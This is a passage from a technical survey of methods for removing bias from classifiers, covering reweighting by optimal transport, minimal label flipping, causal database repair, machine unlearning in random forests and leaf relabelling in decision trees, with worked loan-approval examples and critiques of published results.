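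There are n² possible transfers, so 10,000 records give 100 million unknowns. FairWASP avoids handling them all by assigning a multiplier to each fairness condition. The multipliers determine an amount to add to or subtract from the distance between two records when one transfers weight to the other. This adjustment depends only on the receiving record's sex and label. Once the multipliers are fixed, the program can choose each record's destination separately by finding the smallest adjusted distance. Only the nearest record in each of the four groups (approved men, rejected men, approved women and rejected women) can have the smallest adjusted distance, so the program computes the n² distances once and keeps four per record.

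That leaves only a few Lagrange multipliers to find. A cutting-plane method tries one set of multipliers, checks the resulting weights against the fairness conditions, and uses the result to exclude a region that cannot contain the best multipliers. It repeats this until the remaining error is small. In 2023, this took seconds on a laptop for problems that two commercial solvers could not finish in an hour.

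Xiong and colleagues prove that the linear relaxation, which allows fractional weights, has the same optimum as the original program, provided that no record has two equally good destinations at the optimal constraint multipliers. Each record then sends its entire weight to one destination, so the totals are whole numbers even without a constraint requiring it.

They argue that such ties almost never occur, but this is doubtful when a fairness limit forces the change. The best Lagrange multiplier for that limit is then usually one at which some record is about to switch destination, and an exact solution would split that record's weight. The resulting error is small, because an optimal solution needs to split at most one record per fairness condition. In tests on synthetic data, the program's answers broke the fairness limit only slightly and came close to a commercial solver's optimum.

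Xiong and colleagues then trained small neural networks on Adult and on datasets about drug use and crime. They compared FairWASP with other methods, including reweighing, quantile repair and Calmon and colleagues' transformation. FairWASP usually gave one of the best combinations of approval gap and area under the ROC curve.

### Flipping the fewest labels

Equal approval rates do not ensure that two similar applicants get the same answer. Zhang, Tae and colleagues (2023), in *iFlipper*, make that their condition, known as individual fairness. The user supplies a measure of similarity, which in their tests ignores sex and race, and each similar pair of records i and j gets a weight Wᵢⱼ. The program then looks for new labels y that

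minimise the number of flips, subject to Σ Wᵢⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ| ≤ m

where the sum covers similar pairs and m is the total mismatch that the user will tolerate. Unlike Luong, Ruggieri and Turini's method of 2011, this one can stop short of complete consistency.

Zhang, Tae and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case of it in time bounded by a fixed power of its size unless P = NP. They therefore solve a linear relaxation, in which a label can take any value from 0 to 1, and convert the result back into proper labels.

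Suppose two approved applicants both resemble the same two rejected applicants. This makes four mismatched pairs, each with a weight of 1, and the limit on the total mismatch is 2. The relaxation gives each approved applicant a label of 0.5, so each pair contributes 0.5 and the total is 2. Rounding both labels up to 1 would restore the original data and exceed the limit.

The program instead converts the relaxed solution so that all its fractional labels share a single value. The total mismatch then changes linearly with that value, so moving it to 0 or 1, whichever does not raise the mismatch, keeps the solution within the limit. In the example, both labels become 0, which removes the mismatch but requires two flips. A final step undoes flips one at a time while the limit allows. In the example, it restores one approval, leaving a single flip, which is the best answer.

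This problem grows with the number of similar pairs, so a looser definition of similarity means more work. Adult's 27,133 training records form about 368 million pairs, but at most 542,660 remain if only the 20 nearest neighbours of each record count as similar.

In one test on Adult, iFlipper raised the consistency of the retrained model's decisions for similar people from 0.917 to 0.955, while accuracy fell from 0.855 to 0.853. In another, Zhang, Tae and colleagues tuned iFlipper and three rival methods to about the same consistency. Logistic regression then had an accuracy of 0.844 with iFlipper, compared with 0.826 with the best rival.

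These results don't show that men and women have similar approval rates. A classifier that rejected everybody would be perfectly consistent, and if few women resemble the approved men, most of the approval gap can remain. Zhang, Tae and colleagues do not expect their method to handle group fairness without a new objective.

### Separating acceptable from unacceptable influences

Kamiran and Calders left open how to keep differences that have a legitimate explanation. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by asking the user to divide the attributes into admissible and inadmissible ones. Sex may then influence the outcome only through admissible attributes.

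Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted 44.3% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants. Women tended to apply to departments that admitted a smaller share of applicants, and within departments admissions slightly favoured women. If choice of department is admissible, the overall gap is not evidence of discrimination. An applicant's hobbies might be inadmissible, because they can reveal sex even when the admissions office hides it.

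Capuchin adds and deletes training records until the label Y is independent of the inadmissible attributes I among people with the same admissible attributes A:

P(Y, I | A) = P(Y | A) · P(I | A)

Here I includes sex. Salimi and colleagues prove that any reasonable algorithm trained on data with this property will be fair by their definition. The user does not have to supply a full causal model, as earlier causal methods required, but the result depends heavily on how the user sorts the attributes. If a bank declared occupation admissible, any discrimination that works through occupation would remain.

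One way to enforce the condition is to treat each department as a table of counts, with labels as rows and combinations of inadmissible attributes as columns. Under independence, every column has the same proportions, so the table is the product of one list of row shares and one list of column totals. Matrix factorisation approximates the original with a table of this form. If a department admitted 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, and the totals have to stay fixed, the result is 30 admissions for each sex, as reweighing would produce within that department.

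Another way uses database theory. In a table without duplicate rows, the condition corresponds to a multivalued dependency, which requires every label found in a department to appear there with every combination of inadmissible attributes found in that department. If a department has rows for an admitted woman, a rejected woman and an admitted man, the row for a rejected man is missing. The program can add that row or delete the rejected woman's.

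MaxSAT solvers suit such choices. Each possible record becomes a true-or-false variable for whether it belongs in the repaired table. The dependency provides rules that the solver must satisfy. The solver also receives preferences to keep each original record and leave out each absent one, and it satisfies as many of these as the rules allow. The size of the problem depends on the number of possible attribute combinations, and the number of rules grows faster than the number of combinations because each rule involves a pair of records.

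Salimi and colleagues show that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. The table above illustrates why. The records that remain in a department must fill a complete rectangle of labels and attribute combinations. Whether a row is worth keeping depends on which columns stay, so the program cannot make these choices one by one, and the number of possible rectangles grows exponentially with the number of rows and columns. Vidal and Ferry note that NP-hard problems can still be manageable in practice. They cite comparisons in which better algorithms and hardware made mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster from the early 2000s onwards.

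Salimi and colleagues' most flexible MaxSAT version removed almost 50% of the discrimination on the Adult dataset, with a 1% loss of accuracy. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) reports that the repairs reduced discrimination about as much as deleting all the inadmissible columns did, but kept much higher accuracy, which it attributes to enforcing independence only approximately.

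### Whether a small change to the data keeps the model similar

These methods keep the new data close to the old. Calmon and colleagues hope this will keep the new model close to, for instance, a bank's existing lending policy. Xiong and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. If a function's values at any two records differ by no more than the distance between those records, then its averages on the old and new data differ by no more than the Wasserstein distance between the datasets. A model whose errors vary smoothly from person to person should therefore perform about equally well on both datasets.

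But the bound applies to one fixed function, whereas retraining can select a different model. Decision trees are also not smooth, so the number of altered records is a poor guide to the number of altered decisions. Suppose 100 training records reach a leaf, 51 of them approvals. Flipping two of those approvals reverses the majority, and every future applicant who reaches that leaf gets the opposite decision. At a leaf with 90 approvals, the bank could flip 39 labels without changing anyone's decision.

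Quantile repair moves each attribute by the smallest total distance that makes the groups match, but in the experiments it left the German Credit classifier no better than guessing.

The repair in the iFlipper test may have changed many decisions even though accuracy stayed nearly the same. The original model was wrong about 14.5% of people and the repaired one about 14.7%. The share of decisions that changed could be anywhere from about 0.2%, if the repaired model repeated all the original's mistakes, to 29.2%, if the two models made entirely different mistakes. Xiong and colleagues, Calmon and colleagues, and Zhang, Tae and colleagues all assess their retrained models by fairness and predictive performance, which cannot determine where in such a range a repair falls.

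## Finding and removing the training records behind the bias

Massaging, FairWASP and similar methods adjust the training data until the dataset as a whole meets a target. Another approach first identifies which training records cause the gap between groups. If most of the bank's gap comes from one kind of record, such as loans to self-employed homeowners, the bank can inspect those records and correct or delete them.

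### Measuring a subset's contribution

To measure how much a subset of records contributes to the gap, one removes it, retrains the classifier and compares the gap on test data before and after:

contribution = (gap before − gap after) / gap before

If removing a subset narrows the bank's gap from 0.20 to 0.12, the subset contributes 40%. A contribution of 100% means the gap disappears, and a negative contribution means it widens. Contributions aren't additive, because a classifier can learn the same pattern from several subsets. Removing two subsets that contribute 40% each may close much less than 80% of the gap.

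Testing every subset this way is impossible, because a dataset of 1,000 records has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, a number with 302 digits. Considering only subsets defined by a few attribute conditions, such as people under 30 who rent their homes, leaves fewer to test, and these are also easier for a person to interpret. But if the bank records ten attributes with five possible values each, about 60 million such subsets remain. At one second per retraining, testing them all would take almost two years. A practical method has to make each test faster and run far fewer of them.

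### Estimating the effect on smooth models

Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, describe a system called Gopher that estimates contributions without retraining. It works for models such as logistic regression and neural networks, whose training consists of adjusting numerical parameters θ to minimise a smooth loss function, a measure of how badly the model fits the data. Removing one record from n moves the minimum slightly, and an influence function approximates the move:

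change in θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the removed record, which points in the direction that would make the model fit that record worse. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how strongly the data as a whole constrain the parameters. Gopher then calculates how much this small change in the parameters would alter the gap.

The simplest estimate of a subset's effect on bias adds up the effects of its individual records. This is unreliable when records are similar, because removing one of two near-identical records changes little while the other remains. Gopher therefore uses a second-order formula that partly accounts for these interactions. Pradhan and colleagues warn that even this formula can be inaccurate for large subsets, though it is usually more accurate for subsets whose records share attributes.

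On the Adult dataset, Gopher identified the records of husbands who worked for the federal government for less than 40 hours a week as one of the main sources of the gap between men and women. Pradhan and colleagues trace this to how the data were collected. Some records report household income, which makes married men look like high earners.

Instead of deleting the records in a subset, Gopher can also search for the change that reduces the gap most when applied to all of them. For the federal employees, the best change was to replace "spouse" with "not married" and federal employment with self-employment. This helps show which attributes are responsible, but the new values are false, so it would be a strange way to correct the data.

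Influence functions do not work for decision trees because a tree has no parameters that shift smoothly when a training record is removed. Its conditions either stay the same or change abruptly.

### Forests that can forget records

Random forests need machine unlearning, which updates a trained model as if certain records had never been in its training data, without retraining from scratch. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) introduces the DaRE (data removal-enabled) forest, a type of random forest designed for unlearning.

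A tree algorithm usually chooses each condition by comparing candidates on a score such as the Gini index. For one branch, this is the probability that two randomly drawn records have different labels. The score for a condition is the average over its branches, weighted by their size, and lower is better. Suppose that 100 of the bank's training records reach a node, where the algorithm can split them by income or by savings. The bank then deletes ten approved applicants with high incomes and low savings:

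| | Split by income | Split by savings |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in low branch, before | 10 of 50 | 18 of 60 |
| Approved in high branch, before | 40 of 50 | 32 of 40 |
| Gini index, before | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Approved in low branch, after | 10 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Approved in high branch, after | 30 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Gini index, after | 0.34 | 0.29 |

After the deletion, savings replaces income as the better condition. An ordinary tree stores only the winning condition, so detecting this change would require going through the data again. A DaRE tree also stores the counts for the other candidates, so it can recalculate the scores with very little work.

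To delete a record, the program follows its path down each tree. At every node it subtracts the record from the stored counts and recalculates the scores. If the existing condition is still the best, the program moves on to the next node. If another condition is now better, the program rebuilds only the subtree below that node. It collects the data for the new subtree from the leaves, each of which stores a list of its training records.

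Rebuilding takes longest near the top of the tree, where most of the records pass through each node. In the top few layers, a DaRE tree can therefore use conditions picked at random, without regard to the labels. The program replaces these only if a deletion leaves one branch empty. Further down, it compares a random selection of thresholds for each attribute instead of all of them, so that it has fewer counts to store. Between 5 and 25 thresholds were enough for accurate predictions.

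The time to train a forest is proportional to T·p·n·d, where T is the number of trees, p the number of attributes that the program considers at each node, n the number of records and d the maximum depth. If no condition changes, deleting one record from a tree takes time proportional to p·k·d, where k is the number of thresholds per attribute, and this time does not depend on n. Rebuilding a subtree that holds m records at depth ℓ adds time proportional to p·m·(d − ℓ). In the worst case, every tree changes at the top, and unlearning is no faster than retraining.

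Brophy and Lowd measured the speed-up on 14 datasets by counting how many records they could delete, one after another, in the time it took to retrain once. These are the averages (geometric means):

| | Records chosen at random | Most disruptive of 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No random layers | 257 | 52 |
| Random layers, tolerating 0.1% loss of predictive performance | 366 | 79 |
| Random layers, tolerating 1% loss | 1,272 | 263 |

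The largest dataset had 11 million records. Retraining on it took 1.3 hours, while deleting one record took an average of 0.283 seconds. In that case the random layers raised the error on test data by 0.5%.

These figures don't apply to removing a large subset. At a speed-up of 257, deleting 257 records one by one takes as long as retraining. Deleting 2,000 records, about 4% of Adult, would take nearly eight times as long.

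Including the training data, DaRE forests also took up 6 to 26 times as much memory as an ordinary forest. If the bank had trained an ordinary forest, which has no stored counts, it would have to switch to a DaRE forest before it could unlearn anything, and some decisions would probably change as a result.

HedgeCut, a system from 2021, handles the same problem by preparing for deletions in advance. *FUTURE* (2025) explains that HedgeCut identifies conditions that will remain the best choice even if a limited number of records disappear. For the others, it stores alternative subtrees and switches to one when necessary. Brophy and Lowd point out that HedgeCut doesn't need to keep the training data, but that it works only for forests of extremely randomised trees, and only if the deletions are a very small share of the records. It is therefore better suited to deleting a customer's data on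 request than to showing a bank what would happen without a tenth of its data. For gradient-boosted trees, which are built in sequence to correct one another's errors, *FUTURE* lists two unlearning methods from 2023.

### Searching for the responsible subset

Surve and Pradhan (2024) present FairDebugger in *Example-Based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning*. The system combines DaRE forests with a search for the subsets of training records that contribute most to the gap. It removes all the records in a subset at once, rather than one at a time, and updates the nodes that the removal affects.

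The search starts with every single condition, such as "rents" or "has no savings". It then joins conditions in pairs, the surviving pairs into threes, and so on. Five rules limit the number of combinations:

- Leave out impossible combinations, such as under 50 and over 70.
- Drop any subset below a minimum size, since adding conditions can only make it smaller. A subset above the maximum size stays in the search but not in the results.
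- Stop at a maximum number of conditions, so that people can understand the results.
- Drop a subset that contributes less than either of the two subsets it came from.
- Drop a subset whose removal does not narrow the gap.

The system then ranks the remaining subsets by contribution and presents the top five. (Surve and Pradhan's formula for contribution has the opposite sign to the one above, but their last two rules and their results treat a positive number as an improvement.)

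The rule about contributing less than a parent subset is a heuristic. Because contributions aren't additive, adding another condition or two to an unpromising subset could produce a very important one. The top five are the best subsets the search found, but better ones may exist.

Surve and Pradhan (2025), in *Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning*, renamed the system FUME and reported how much the rules reduce the search. On German Credit, the search examined 2,299 subsets: 59 with one condition, 1,322 with two, 502 with three and 416 with four. They calculate that the rules eliminated more than 99% of the possible subsets with three or four conditions. This overstates the reduction, because their total counts every pair of subsets from the previous level, including pairs the search could never join. Even so, 2,299 tests are manageable. The 2024 search took about two minutes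 on German Credit and nearly an hour and a half on New York Stop-Question-Frisk, on a computer with a 3.2 GHz AMD processor.

### What the search found

Surve and Pradhan looked for subsets containing 5% to 15% of the training records. The table lists the two subsets that contributed most to the approval gap in Adult and in the police data, and the subsets ranked first and third for German Credit. In the police data, the forest predicts whether officers frisked the person they stopped.

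| Dataset and protected attribute | Subset | Share of records | Reduction in gap | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | Overdrawn account, many dependants | 5.00% | 97.79% | −3.42% |
| German Credit, age | Bank instalment plan, no other debtors | 12.00% | 93.38% | −0.68% |
| Adult, sex | Men with bachelor's degrees | 11.67% | 51.89% | +1.47% |
| Adult, sex | Middle-aged people in sales | 6.54% | 36.43% | +1.04% |
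| Stop-Question-Frisk, race | Women | 6.51% | 100% | −1.78% |
| Stop-Question-Frisk, race | Light people not suspected of casing a target | 6.44% | 39.95% | −0.62% |

On Adult, removing the men with bachelor's degrees halved the gap and slightly improved accuracy. In 2025, Surve and Pradhan used a cruder method, removing every member of the disadvantaged group who had an unfavourable label. On Adult this cut the gap by 74.4%, but accuracy fell by almost 15%. On the police data it reversed the gap and made it eight times as large.

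The subsets responsible for the bias depend on the measure of fairness. For equalized odds on Adult, the top subset was married people in executive and managerial jobs, and removing their records cut the gap by 95.86%. For predictive parity, which requires favourable predictions to be correct equally often in each group, removing any one subset reduced the gap by at most 2.32%.

Surve and Pradhan also tried to explain why particular subsets matter. In some of the German Credit subsets, older people had good credit labels much more often than younger people. In the Adult dataset they found no such difference, but removing the people in sales made sex 34% less important to the forest's predictions and occupation 31% more important.

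The German Credit results seem to come from a test set of only 200 people, judging by the reported percentages. In Surve and Pradhan's introductory example, older people are about 10% more likely than younger people to get a good rating. Among 200 people, changing about ten decisions would close a gap that size. The search compared more than 2,000 subsets on these same people and picked the best ones, so some of the reductions above 90% may be due to chance.

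Results on a larger dataset were more modest. Among 139,833 Californians in a 2015 census survey, the top subset was private-sector employees who worked overtime, and removing their records cut the gap in predicted incomes by 27.32%. Surve and Pradhan attributed this to the size of the dataset, and found that removing subsets with more than 30% of the records could reduce the gap by about 70%. But chance also has less effect on results from a larger test set.

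Deleting these records to repair the classifier is hard to justify without a further reason, because nobody has shown that the incomes of the men with bachelor's degrees are wrong. Surve and Pradhan present their system as a diagnostic tool that points a data scientist to records worth checking for wrong labels or for groups with too little data. They do not report how many individual decisions change when they remove a subset.

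### The subset that contains every woman

For the police data, the system's top result for closing the gap between racial groups is to delete all records of women. This is the least useful result because it gives an analyst no particular group of records to check for errors, and the resulting forest would make predictions about women without having been trained on any.

In 2025, Surve and Pradhan explained that sex is highly correlated with race in this subset, so a forest that can't use sex also depends less on race. Without women in the training data, sex has the same value in every record and no tree can split on it. But women are only 6.51% of the records, so for most people, knowing their sex can help little in predicting their race. If the forest's use of sex were the problem, deleting the sex column would be a simpler remedy to test, and it would keep all the records.

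The reported numbers are also hard to believe. Removing the women's records reportedly cut the gap by exactly 100% on statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. The two groups' rates of positive labels differ in the police data (38.32% and 30.16%), so by Bargh and colleagues' result, only a classifier no better than chance could satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds. Yet Surve and Pradhan report that relevant attributes, such as signs of a drug deal, became more important to the forest's predictions, which would be odd if the forest did no better than chance. Their measure of equalized odds may let a difference in true positive rates offset one in false positive rates, or the calculation may contain an error. Either way, these results are weak evidence that removing the women's records produced a fair forest.

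### How accurate the estimates are

Surve and Pradhan make two claims about the accuracy of unlearning that seem to conflict, and the 2025 paper repeats both. The first is that unlearning estimates contributions correctly for subsets of up to 5% of the data, but is off by as much as 25% in either direction for subsets of 5% to 15%. The second is that the unlearned forest has almost the same fairness as a retrained one, even for larger subsets. This second claim comes from a test on German Credit with 1,000 random subsets and 1,000 defined by attribute conditions.

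Both can be true, because one describes contributions and the other describes the gap itself. Suppose the original gap is 0.10, and removing a subset reduces it to 0.08 with retraining and 0.06 with unlearning. These two gaps differ by only 0.02, but the subset's contribution is 20% with retraining and 40% with unlearning, because the calculation divides by the small original gap.

The differences that Surve and Pradhan observed between the two forests may come from randomness in training and not from any fault in the unlearning. Brophy and Lowd prove that unlearning in a DaRE forest is exact, meaning that it produces each possible forest with the same probability as retraining does. Training involves random choices, so two forests trained on the same data can have different gaps even if nobody unlearns anything. Retraining several times on the same data would show how much variation to expect.

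Whatever its cause, an uncertainty of 25 percentage points would make the ranking unreliable, because the top five subsets for German Credit range only from 89.91% to 97.79%. According to the 2025 paper, the reported reductions come from forests retrained from scratch without the subset, so errors in unlearning should not affect the final figures. Those errors could still have led the search to discard a better subset. An owner who uses such a system can at least retrain several times without each leading candidate, which takes a few dozen retrainings instead of thousands.

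### Removing records in part

There are other options besides deleting a record or keeping it. In *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that complete removal was carried over from privacy law, where it is necessary, and often goes too far when the aim is fairness.

For a linear model trained on Adult, the effect of removing a single record on the approval gap had almost no correlation with the effect on the model's general performance (−0.11, on a scale from −1 to 1). Removing the records that widen the gap most can therefore also remove information that the model needs. About half of the records widened the gap, most of them only slightly. A method that deletes the worst 20% treats borderline records the same as the most harmful ones and leaves many other harmful records in place. It can also create a gap in the opposite direction.

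Qiao and colleagues instead reduce the influence of each record by its own amount. Let rᵢ be the share of record i's influence to remove, so that 1 means deletion, 0 means no change and a negative number makes the record count for more. Let gᵢ and uᵢ be the estimated changes in the gap and in the model's loss if the record were deleted. The program chooses the shares to

minimise Σ rᵢgᵢ + λ Σ rᵢ²

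subject to two conditions. The estimated reduction in the gap must not exceed the gap itself, which guards against overshooting, and the estimated loss must not rise. The term with λ discourages large changes to any one record. If neither condition comes into play, the solution is rᵢ = −gᵢ / 2λ. A record whose deletion would narrow the gap by 0.002 then loses four times as much influence as one whose deletion would narrow it by 0.0005.

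Like FairWASP, Qiao and colleagues' method gives each record its own weight, but its weights need not be whole numbers. In their experiments, the weights improved both fairness and predictive performance for most of the unlearning methods they tried, and added only a few seconds of computing. The method estimates each record's effect with influence functions, so it does not apply directly to trees. The bank could train a tree on the weighted records, but the weights would reflect each record's effect on a different kind of model.

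Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, give a theoretical reason for caution about approximate unlearning. They study models that minimise squared error, where the owner has the records to forget but only a sample of the rest. The extra error compared with full retraining depends on the share of records to forget and how much they differ from the others. A search for the sources of unfairness tends to select large, unusual subsets, which are hard to unlearn approximately. DaRE forests avoid this error because they keep all the data and unlearn exactly.

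### Moving the bias to another group

Closing the gap for one protected attribute may open a gap for another. The most direct evidence comes from vision models, which classify photographs, rather than from decision trees trained on tables of records.

In *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025) trained image classifiers on data with misleading patterns, then made them unlearn the biased examples. One classifier was trained to recognise smiles in celebrity photographs, using a training set with about 60,000 smiling women and 10,000 smiling men. Unlearning improved its statistical parity between men and women by up to 97.37%, with little loss of accuracy. In a test on ordinary objects, where the researchers had put a red patch on half of the bird pictures, the improvement was at most 30.28%. The researchers knew in advance which pattern was misleading in each experiment,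 so they did not have to search for it.

Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) found in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* that making a model forget one group can change its results for another. They used three versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to sort photographs of faces into young women, young men, old women and old men. They then made it forget the category of young women. With two of their three methods, CLIP no longer put any photograph in that category, and its accuracy on old women rose by 60 to 71 percentage points. CLIP tended to classify photographs of young women as old women, because it represents faces of the same sex as more alike than faces of the same age.

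Haruna and colleagues also report that the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups widened from 0.73 to 0.97 in one version of CLIP. Most of this increase arose because they kept young women in the comparison, although CLIP was meant to forget that category and its accuracy there should therefore fall to zero. Their third method narrowed the difference to 0.53, but accuracy on the three remaining groups fell from 54.54% to 33.14%, and CLIP still recognised 64.30% of the young women. All three methods altered CLIP's internal representations of the categories or images and left the training records in place, so the experiment cannot show how removing training data would affect a forest.

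Surve and Pradhan measured each forest's gap for a single protected attribute, which was race in the police data. They deleted every woman from the training records but did not report whether the resulting forest treated men and women differently.

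## Flipping the decisions at a tree's leaves one at a time

Retraining on altered data can change any part of a classifier. A bank whose classifier is a decision tree can instead keep every condition and change only the decisions at some leaves. Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy introduced this repair, called leaf relabelling, in *Discrimination aware decision tree learning* (2010). The bank needs to know each person's sex to choose which leaves to change, but it doesn't need to know the sex of new applicants unless a condition in the tree refers to it.

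### Scoring each leaf

The program first runs the training records through the tree and counts the men, the women and the two kinds of label at each leaf. From these counts it works out what flipping the leaf would cost and gain. Suppose that a leaf holds m of the M men and w of the W women, and that a of its labels are "approve" and r are "reject", out of n records in the whole dataset. Then

accuracy lost = |a − r| / n

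parity gained = w/W − m/M if the leaf rejects, or m/M − w/W if it approves

A leaf normally predicts the majority label of its training records, so flipping it can't raise accuracy on those records. If the parity gained is negative, the flip would widen the gap, so the program ignores that leaf. It ranks the other leaves by parity gained divided by accuracy lost and flips them in that order until the gap is within the limit.

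Suppose the bank wants to cut its gap from 0.20 to at most 0.05, and that three leaves would help:

| Leaf | Decision | Men | Women | Labelled "approve" | Parity gained | Accuracy lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reject | 10 | 40 | 20 | 0.0833 | 0.010 | 8.3 |
| B | Reject | 30 | 30 | 28 | 0.0250 | 0.004 | 6.3 |
| C | Approve | 60 | 5 | 40 | 0.0875 | 0.015 | 5.8 |

Approving everyone at leaf A adds 40/400 = 0.10 to the women's approval rate and 10/600 = 0.0167 to the men's, so the gap narrows by 0.0833. Correct decisions at the leaf fall from 30 to 20, which lowers accuracy over the 1,000 records by 10/1,000 = 0.010.

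The program flips A first, which brings the gap to 0.117. Flipping B then brings it to 0.092, and flipping C brings it to 0.004. Together, the three flips lower accuracy by 0.029. Flipping only A and C would bring the gap to 0.029, well within the limit, and lower accuracy by 0.025. B has a better ratio than C, but flipping it reduces the gap too little to make flipping C unnecessary.

The extra flip also raises the share of decisions changed from 11.5% (115 decisions) when flipping only A and C to 17.5% when flipping all three. Approving 60 more women would change only 6% of decisions and bring the gap to exactly 0.05. Flipping a leaf is less efficient partly because it changes the outcome for both sexes, since the bank also approves ten men at leaf A and turns down five women at leaf C.

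### Why choosing the leaves is a knapsack problem

Every applicant reaches exactly one leaf, so the gains and losses from different leaves simply add up. If xᵢ is 1 for a flipped leaf and 0 for any other, the bank wants to

minimise Σ xᵢ · (accuracy lost)ᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢ · (parity gained)ᵢ ≥ 0.15

This is equivalent to choosing which leaves not to flip. Flipping all three would narrow the gap by 0.1958, which is 0.0458 more than the bank needs. The bank can therefore leave unflipped any leaves whose gains add up to no more than 0.0458, and it wants to choose those whose flipping would reduce accuracy the most. This has the same form as the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. A leaf's weight is its parity gain, and its value is the accuracy that would be lost by flipping it. The weight limit is 0.0458, and only leaf B fits within it.

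Gains do not add up like this for every goal. In *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse*, Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2024) change leaf decisions so that more rejected applicants have a realistic way to win approval, such as paying off an existing loan. People from several other leaves may be able to reach the same approving leaf, and some may be able to reach more than one. Flipping different leaves can therefore help the same people, so Kanamori and colleagues treat choosing which leaves to flip as a set cover problem instead.

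The knapsack problem is NP-hard, and ranking by ratio is fast but can miss the best answer. Qafari and van der Aalst (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Process Mining*, replace the ranking with dynamic programming and rounding. The bank could do this by rounding each gain to the nearest 0.001, which makes 150 steps up to the target of 0.15. The program would take the leaves one at a time and record the smallest accuracy loss that reaches each step. The work is proportional to the number of leaves times 150, and the answer is the best one apart from rounding error. A simpler improvement is to go back and undo any flips that are no longer necessary, which in the example would restore leaf B. A constraint solver can also choose the flips.

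Qafari and van der Aalst use their trees to find out why cases in an organisation run late. They treat overloaded employees as the protected group, because a tree that only attributes delays to the busiest people is unfair and uninformative. In one test, they added artificial discrimination to data on permit applications. The repair cut the gap from 0.26 to the limit of 0.05 and lowered accuracy from 0.84 to 0.79.

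They also consider allowing flips in only one direction, and warn that the program may then miss its target. If the bank were willing to add approvals but not withdraw any, it could flip only A and B, and its gap would stay at 0.092.

### Growing the tree differently

The 2010 method combines leaf relabelling with a new way of growing the tree. An ordinary algorithm picks the condition that best separates approvals from rejections. Kamiran and colleagues also measured how well each condition separates men from women, and tried subtracting this second score from the first, dividing the first by the second, and adding the two. Subtraction favours conditions that predict the label without revealing sex, so it seems the natural choice.

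Neither subtracting nor dividing reduced discrimination significantly, according to *FairUDT* (Zahid, Ali and colleagues, 2025), which Kamiran co-wrote. *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models* (Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, 2013), an overview, calls the result a "surprising failure" and asks for more research into the reasons. One possible reason is that the score for a single condition often has only an indirect connection to the goal for the whole tree, a general weakness described in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović, 2023).

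Kamiran and colleagues adopted the sum of the two scores because it gave better results with relabelling. The sum is higher for conditions that separate men from women, which helps because relabelling works best on leaves where one sex predominates. If a leaf holds 60 of the bank's men and 40 of its women, the same proportions as among all applicants, flipping it gains 60/600 − 40/400 = 0. Flipping a leaf with 40 women and no men gains 0.10.

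According to the 2013 overview, leaf relabelling eliminated the gap on Adult at what Kamiran and colleagues call a "reasonably high accuracy", whereas altering the training data left a gap of 3.32 percentage points. Unlike retraining, relabelling can continue until the gap disappears on a separate validation set, but it works only for trees.

### Flipping leaves in a forest

In a random forest, flipping a leaf changes only one tree's vote. Suppose that leaf A belongs to one of 30 trees and that approval takes 16 votes. Flipping it gives each of the 50 applicants there one more vote for approval, but the forest's decision changes only for those who had exactly 15. If there are eight of them, the bank gets eight new approvals, rather than the 50 it would get with a single tree. Applicants who had fewer than 15 votes move closer to the threshold, so a later flip in another tree may get them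 approved. The gain from flipping several leaves is therefore not always the sum of their separate gains, and choosing which leaves to flip is no longer a simple knapsack problem.

Abebe, Lucchese and Orlando (2022), in *EiFFFeL*, deal with this by measuring the whole forest again after each change. The user sets a limit on the gap and a limit on the loss of accuracy. The program picks the tree with the widest gap of its own and scores that tree's leaves with the 2010 formulas. It then follows one of two strategies:

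- Tree-based flipping changes every leaf in the tree that has a positive parity gain, then moves on to another tree.
- Leaf-based flipping changes only the leaf with the best ratio, then looks again for the tree with the widest gap.

Both strategies stop when the forest meets the fairness limit, reaches the accuracy limit or has no more leaves to offer. (The published pseudocode has a sign error that would select leaves whose flipping widens the gap, but the accompanying explanation is correct.)

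Tree-based flipping changes a tree drastically. Once the program has flipped every leaf with a positive gain, the tree approves everyone in the leaves where women are overrepresented and rejects everyone in the leaves where men are. The labels no longer influence its decisions, and it serves only to offset the other trees. With leaf-based flipping, a tree usually stops being the worst after a few flips, so the program spreads its changes across the forest.

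Abebe and colleagues tested both strategies without limiting the loss of accuracy. Besides Adult and COMPAS, they used Bank Marketing, a dataset of 45,211 clients of a Portuguese bank. The forest predicts which clients will open a term deposit, and the protected groups are people under 25 and everyone else.

| Dataset | Gap limit | Gap, tree-based | Accuracy, tree-based | Gap, leaf-based | Accuracy, leaf-based |
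|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | No repair | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Adult | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Adult | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Bank Marketing | No repair | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| COMPAS | No repair | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
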